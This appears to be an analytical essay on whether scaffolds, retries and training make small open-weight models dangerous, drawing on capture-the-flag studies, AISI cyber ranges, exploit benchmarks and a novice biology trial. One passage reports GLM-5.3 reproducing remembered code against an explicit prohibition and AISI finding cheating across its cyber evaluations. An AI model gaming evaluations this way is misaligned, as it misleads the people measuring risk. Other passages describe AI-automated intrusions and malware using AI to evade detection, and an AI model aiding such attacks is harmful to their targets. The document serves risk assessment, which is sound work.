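Reports of flaws are hard to verify, but some security exercises have an almost perfect checker. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the agent has to recover a hidden string of text, called a flag, from a practice target, and it learns at once whether the flag is correct.

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) measured how much someone with little money could improve an agent on such exercises. Their agent used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a small open model. On a single attempt, it solved 58% of the 36 exercises in the main test, which came from a competition for high-school students. Using eight hours on a data-centre graphics card to improve the agent cost less than $36 and raised its score by at least 23 percentage points, a relative gain of more than 40%.

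Much of this gain came from repeated attempts, since the higher score counts an exercise as solved if any attempt succeeds, while the 58% is for a single attempt. If the agent had a 58% chance on every exercise, two independent attempts would solve 82% of them. The agent did better when it used an earlier failure to adjust its approach than when it started over. More attempts and longer runs also raised scores on two harder sets of exercises, but with diminishing returns. In long runs the agent often repeated the same command without making progress, much like Qwen3-8B in AppWorld.

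Whether an agent can retry depends on the target as well as the checker. Someone with a copy of a locked file can attack it any number of times, but a live login page may lock the account after a few failures. Wei and colleagues call the second kind stateful, because it keeps a record of what the attacker has done. An attacker may get only one chance at such a target, so they have to improve the agent beforehand on practice copies. That took much more computation, so on a small budget the large gains were available only where the agent could retry.

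The study measured how much scaffolding improved performance but did not give a larger model the same help, so it doesn't show whether the gap between small and larger models narrowed. Its exercises were also short, and those in the main test were meant for teenagers.

### Seventy short tasks and one long attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested the same open models on short tasks and on a long simulated attack. Its July 2026 report, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, covers GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

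The short part has 70 tasks, each testing a specific skill. AISI sorts them by the experience a person would need to solve them. Someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security could usually solve the easiest 18, while the hardest eight require more than ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

The long part takes place on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 sequential steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made 10 runs of up to 100 million tokens each, and AISI recorded the average number of steps completed.

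AISI expresses the gap as the time since the release of a closed model with similar results.

| Open model | Closest match on 70 short tasks | Months behind | Result on the 32-step range | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | Level with Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 |

Both models trailed by more on the long attack than on the short tasks. The difference was more striking for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but got less far in the long attack than Sonnet 4.5, which was not a leading model for cyber work even at its release. An average score on short tasks evidently leaves out something that matters in a long attack.

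Harder individual steps don't obviously explain the difference. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 at all four difficulty levels on the short tasks, but the highest level had only eight tasks, so a weakness there could easily go unnoticed.

AISI considers the range results weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges, although the others gave broadly similar results. It also did not try especially hard to find the best prompts and tools for the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The underestimate could be larger on long attacks than on short tasks, given how much the choice of scaffold changed small models' scores on command-line tasks.

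The step counts also can't show why a model stopped. GLM-5.2 progressed about as fast as Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. It may have lacked the security knowledge for the next step, or it may have lost track of what it had learned earlier in the run. Missing knowledge would be the likelier cause if most runs ended at the same step, since accumulated mistakes would tend to end runs at different steps. A direct test would start the model at the step where it usually stalls, with the earlier work done and a short, accurate summary of it.

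Neither of these models is small. Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, so even its active parameters exceed the limit used here. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives 320 billion parameters for GLM-5.3. GLM-5.2 is presumably about the same size, since CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports Z.ai's statement that the two share a base model.

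A 32-billion-parameter model would probably stall earlier than these did, but this is an inference, since AISI did not report on models of that size. Size also did not reliably predict progress among the models it tested. On these figures, DeepSeek V4-Pro is about five times as large as GLM-5.2 but did not get as far on the range.

Low prices could make up for some of the difference. AISI estimates that a full run cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with Opus 4.5, so 70 attempts with the open model would cost about as much as one with the closed model. The extra attempts would help only if some of them got past the point where runs usually get stuck, and if an attacker could keep trying on the network.

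### An open model completes the range

Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, got further. In joint tests by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), it averaged 17 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 is larger still, with 2.8 trillion parameters according to Park's *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (2026).

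Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, while the best closed models completed it in six and seven. With so few runs, Kimi K3's true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. Still, its one success rules out the strongest sceptical claim about open models, that none can finish a task that would take an expert about 20 hours.

The institutes conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The range has no defenders or defensive software, and actions that would set off an alarm carry no penalty. The range's builders also made sure a route to the target existed.

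The differences between these models at each step may be small. If every step were equally hard and the first failure ended the run, averages of 11, 17 and 28.5 steps would correspond to success rates of about 92%, 96% and 99% per step. Kimi K3 would then complete about a quarter of its runs, and the American models about four-fifths. The actual completion rates were somewhat lower, possibly because the later steps are harder, but ten runs are too few to be sure.

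Compounding could therefore turn a difference too small to notice in 70 short tasks into the wider gap on the range, even without a separate weakness in planning. Under either explanation, small models would do badly in long attacks.

Open models also fall short on difficult tasks that involve a single program. UK AISI and CAISI used ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks that test how far a model gets in turning a known flaw in the software behind the Chrome browser into an attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, the most serious outcome, while the most capable closed models did so on an average of 20 tasks.

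CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4-Pro, which used 285 difficult capture-the-flag exercises, showed the same pattern. CAISI estimated the model's score at 32% from a subset of the exercises, compared with 46% for Opus 4.6 and 71% for GPT-5.5. These exercises have a flag to check, so a reliable checker does not by itself close the gap on hard problems. The budget of about a million tokens per exercise may have limited how much the models could gain by retrying.

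### Better results from further training

GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026, suggests that training can improve a model's performance on long attacks without making the model larger. The security company Irregular tests models on simulated attacks in which they must choose a route, coordinate steps that depend on one another, and recover when an approach fails. GLM-5.2 solved none of them. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model often completed an early stage but could not use that progress to finish the attack.

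Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Z.ai attributes the model's security skills to further training in longer and more varied environments. Training also improved small models at repairing software, and it might help them with attacks too, but GLM-5.3 started from a much larger base model.

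The newer model, GLM-5.3, still appears to be better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. In Z.ai's own tests, which nobody had independently verified when CNA reported them, it scored 84.5% at finding and confirming flaws, compared with 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%.

In Anthropic's own tests, GLM-5.3 came close to Claude Mythos Preview, an older closed model. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, combined known browser flaws into a working attack after eight hours of work, at a cost of about $20. Researchers gave it 20 minutes of attention, so a little human help may make a large difference. Even GLM-5.3-Flash may have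 more than 40 billion parameters, and Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3.

Memorisation complicates the results on finding flaws. In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in well-known open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code recalled from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, since a model that remembers the original can spot what has changed. Even when Irregular prohibited reproducing remembered code, the model repeatedly did so and used the code to reach correct answers. Closed models have done the same, and AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. These problems affect both short tests and ranges, so they don't obviously favour either side of the comparison.

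Other recent estimates of the gap vary. Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind the best closed models on an index of cyber ability from the research group Epoch AI. The smallest gap comes from the evaluation company Vals, which tested models on two simulated company networks. An open DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks on average, and Daybreak, OpenAI's most advanced model for cyber work, completed 81%, according to the-geek.ru's Russian news report *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. The news report describes the models as carrying out multi-stage instructions. If those instructions supplied part of the plan, the tests would have been easier than finding a way through a network unaided.

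### A better-defended network

Leading models can now do more than The Last Ones requires. AISI's newer range, Zero Energy, simulates a company network with strong protections and no deliberately planted attack route. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in every completed run. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. However, a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, and no security team was watching for intruders.

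The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* ranked GPT-5.6 Sol first in July on The Last Ones, a weakly defended network, but the model failed every run on Zero Energy, which is better defended. Success against a weakly defended network is therefore a poor guide to success against a stronger one. Kimi K3 has completed even The Last Ones only once in ten runs.

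## Whether weakness on long tasks limits the added hazard

There is no good evidence yet that a small model can complete an attack as long as The Last Ones. Sceptics infer that scaffolds and extra computation make openly released small models little more dangerous. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Serious harm requires long, autonomous work.
2. Small models fail at such work.
3. Scaffolding does not change that.
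4. Scaffolding therefore adds little to the hazard of small models.

The added hazard is the harm that people could do with a small model and a scaffold beyond what they could do with the model alone. The argument that weakness on long tasks limits this hazard works only if its premises hold for every serious harm, for everyone who might use the model, and for as long as copies of it exist. Results on software repair already count against the broadest form of the premise about scaffolding, since training and repeated attempts greatly improved small agents on work of about a hundred steps. Sceptics can still claim that nothing yet lets a small model complete the kinds of long work that serious harm requires.

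### Why long work could be a bottleneck

A project fails if any essential part of it fails. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls an ability a bottleneck capability if it most directly determines whether someone can cause a given harm. If the bottleneck is carrying a plan through to the end, a scaffold that doubles a model's score on short exercises may add almost no hazard.

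Evidence from cyberattacks gives this view some support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which covers evidence published before December 2025, found no reports of an AI system carrying out a real attack from start to finish on its own. In research settings, agents ran irrelevant commands, lost track of the state of the operation and failed to recover from simple errors. Leading models have since completed long simulated attacks, so the finding is out of date for them. But small models failed in much the same ways in AppWorld and on practice security exercises.

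Open models in general may be weaker on long tasks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, put them about four months behind closed models on an index of mathematics, coding, reasoning and language tests, but up to eight months behind on METR's time horizons. AISI suggests that open models may struggle more with long agentic tasks, or that their developers may work harder to raise scores on popular benchmarks.

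Many harmful projects also lack a quick, safe way to check intermediate steps, which makes extra attempts much less useful. A programmer can run tests in seconds, but someone carrying out a physical process may see no sign of a mistake for days, and by then the materials may be gone. Testing one stage of an attack on the real target may alert it.

Some experts cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* argue that novices who wanted to build biological or chemical weapons would still struggle to acquire equipment, obtain regulated materials and carry out complex procedures. A better scaffold on a laptop would help, at most, with the procedures.

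### Harms made of many short tasks

Fraud and mass manipulation don't require long autonomous work. One weak stage can ruin a long project, but a campaign of separate attempts loses almost nothing when one of them fails. If one message in 1,000 deceives its reader, 100,000 messages deceive about 100 people. A scaffold that doubled the success rate would double the number of victims, even though 99.8% of the messages would still fail.

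The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes recent trends to AI more confidently where the tasks are short. It says AI very likely contributed to the rise in deepfakes and phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords or money). It suggests that AI contributed only a little to the rise in thefts of data and login details, and that other factors probably mattered more.

Persuasion is the clearest case in which cheap methods can make up for a model's small size. AISI had people discuss political issues with a model and measured how far their views moved. Larger models were more persuasive, but training a model specifically to persuade made more difference than making it larger. Smaller open models with this training could rival larger, more expensive ones. One of the methods resembled best-of-N sampling: a trained reward model predicted which replies would be most persuasive,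 and the model gave those.

The most persuasive models also tended to make less accurate claims, but that would do little to deter a manipulator. It is less clear how much harm such models would do outside an experiment. In another AISI study, people who researched political questions with AI ended up no more misinformed than people who searched the web. But those people were looking for information, and a model trained to mislead them could have a different effect.

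Sceptics could reply that they mean catastrophes, such as a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid. That restriction makes their premise more plausible, but it also limits their conclusion to catastrophes. Scaffolds could still add a good deal to the total harm from fraud.

### A person who plans and checks

A person could also make the plan, give the model one stage at a time and check each result. Suppose a job has 32 stages and the model has a 90% chance of success at each. If it tries each stage once and nobody corrects its mistakes, its chance of completing the job is 0.9^32, or about 3%.

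Now suppose the person can always tell whether a stage has succeeded, and lets the model try each stage up to three times. All three attempts fail with probability 0.1^3, or one in a thousand, so each stage succeeds 99.9% of the time. The chance of completing all 32 stages is then 0.999^32, or about 97%. On average, the person checks only about 36 attempts.

This result depends on several favourable assumptions. Each table row below the second changes one of the second row's assumptions. If the check misses a failure, the whole job fails.

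| Assumptions | Chance of completing the job |
|---|---|
| One attempt per stage, no check | 3% |
| Up to three attempts per stage, perfect check | 97% |
| The check misses one failure in ten | 69% |
| The check misses half of all failures | 18% |
| Each failure has a 20% chance of ending the project | 49% |
| The model has only a 10% chance per attempt at one of the stages | 26% |

The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent and that someone can divide the job into stages in advance, as in the million-move puzzle. If the model always makes the same mistake at some stage, the person has to do that stage themselves or find another way.

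Where the assumptions hold, a competent supervisor could remove most of a small model's disadvantage on long tasks. A model with a 70% chance of success at each stage would complete the job unaided about once in 90,000 tries. With a perfect check and up to six attempts per stage, it would succeed about 98% of the time, and the supervisor would check about 46 attempts, compared with 36 for the stronger model.

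Attackers already divide work this way with larger models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, one AI developer reported in November 2025 that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion, with people stepping in only for critical decisions. If those percentages measure labour, the same people could in principle run five to ten times as many intrusions. The Report describes this kind of collaboration as typical of cyber operations, with people setting the strategy, breaking the operation into subtasks and intervening when the system makes an error.

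Someone who can check every stage of a difficult project probably knows enough to do many of the stages unaided, so AI mainly helps them work faster and on a larger scale. A novice might gain a new ability but has more trouble telling a good result from a bad one. Researchers still disagree about whether AI helps experts or novices more in developing weapons.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

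Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much models help novices with long physical work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers turned off.

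Participants spent eight weeks on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the procedures or told them which materials to use, but they could attempt each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting success by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. If two more people in the model group had finished, that group would have had the higher rate.

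The trial was too small because the tasks proved harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is therefore weak evidence that models make no difference, but it makes a very large benefit from the models of the time unlikely.

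Other measures slightly favoured the models. Hong and colleagues pooled the five tasks and estimated that success on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with models, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than the main measure. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the model group reached the step. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with models and 55% without.

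These participants managed the long task themselves. They kept the project going for weeks, did the physical work and decided what to try next, while the models answered questions. But the participants often lacked a good way to check the answers. In one task, the models frequently recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

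Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. People who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, the only task with enough successes for this comparison. In the 32-stage example, these novices would have plenty of attempts but an unreliable check. Someone with laboratory training would have a better check, but the trial didn't include such people.

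Models helped novices more with a shorter task. AISI asked people without relevant expertise to write a laboratory plan, and found that the odds of producing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high for those using leading models as for those using only the internet. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, that would mean a success rate of 54% with models. Writing a plan takes much less time than carrying it out, so the two studies fit the sceptics' view that help with short tasks doesn't easily lead to a finished project.

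However, AISI also says that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. AISI gives no figures for this result, and more persistent people may have both used the model more and succeeded more often for other reasons.

The trial is only indirect evidence about small models. Its participants used large models from mid-2025. Small models of that period knew less, so they would presumably have helped less, though newer models of any size may help more. The trial also compared using models with using none, whereas the sceptics' conclusion is about what scaffolding adds to a model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case or as an estimate for models with added scaffolding and tools. However, the trial left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory,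 which would make a real project harder.

### Improvements after release

The premise that scaffolding doesn't help also has to keep holding, because released weights remain available while scaffolds and training methods improve. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a reasoning model's effective capabilities can grow after development when users give it more computation. Outside teams have reportedly used scaffolds to reveal greater cyber capabilities in some models than pre-release tests had found.

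AISI measured two such gains on leading models. In late 2024, the best outside scaffolds raised the average success rate on SWE-bench by almost 40%, though the advantage has since shrunk. In the other test, AISI's staff spent two weeks improving a cyber agent's instructions, tools and structure. The agent's score rose by nearly 10 percentage points, and it needed about 13% as many tokens as an unoptimised scaffold to reach a 25% success rate. A small model might gain more or less than this, but an evaluation with a basic scaffold can underestimate what users will achieve later.

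In its July 2026 assessment of larger open models, AISI concluded that openly releasing models with dangerous capabilities creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". It also treats open models' lag behind closed models as time for defenders to prepare. The same reasoning applies to small models, whose lag is probably longer, so their weakness on long tasks may delay a hazard without preventing it. AISI cautions that its cyber results don't support conclusions about other capabilities.

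Tse and colleagues recommend judging an open model by the most a well-resourced user could get it to do through further training. They also want developers to retest a model when its tools or agent capabilities change. One expert team can remove a model's safeguards or build a scaffold and then share the result, so most users don't need the skill to do either themselves.

Scaffolds can also weaken the protection developers get from filtering hazardous material out of training data. Tse and colleagues consider this filtering one of the most durable defences for open models, since users can't reactivate knowledge that a model never acquired. But a model with a search tool can still use dangerous information that the tool retrieves, and testing the model alone would miss this.

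The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai also gives sceptics some support. It recommends only light measures for models well below the frontier, and cites evidence that removing safeguards unlocks less dangerous capability in smaller models. Concordia AI is a safety organisation, but Z.ai develops GLM-5.3 and has a commercial interest in keeping the rules for open models light. The recommendation also depends on how an evaluator decides that a model is well below the frontier, since SWE-Master-32B would have looked harmlessly weak at software work before its training.

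Tse and colleagues also recommend assessing marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing tools make possible. By this standard, a small model may add little even if it can do long tasks, because anyone who can download it can usually download or rent a larger one. Its advantage is that it runs privately on cheap hardware. The largest open models need substantial computing power and expertise, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of them to come mainly from well-resourced groups. A scaffold that made a small model nearly as capable as those models would give many more people access to some of the same capabilities.

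### Documented misuse

The clearest public cases of misuse, such as the intrusion with 80–90% automation, involve models that run on a company's servers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes experimental malware that, while running, queries an AI service for code to help it avoid detection. The provider can disrupt such malware by suspending the attacker's account. Attackers could avoid this by building a model into the malware, but the Report says current models are too large and need too much computing power. Progress in small models could weaken that obstacle.

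The Report's chapter on cyberattacks identifies no case of an attacker running a small model on their own computer. That is weak evidence about how often it happens, because much of the evidence comes from AI companies that monitor their own services. Nobody can monitor a model running offline in the same way, and Tse and colleagues point out that developers of open models can't observe misuse or trace it back to its source.

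*Beyond the Binary* (2026), an essay on open models, acknowledges that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but similarly warns against taking this as evidence of safety. That warning seems too strong for catastrophes, which people would notice even if they never learned which model the attacker had used. The absence of such events is at least some evidence that the open models released so far don't make them easy to cause. It is much weaker evidence about fraud, where a small model could have written thousands of messages without anyone finding out.
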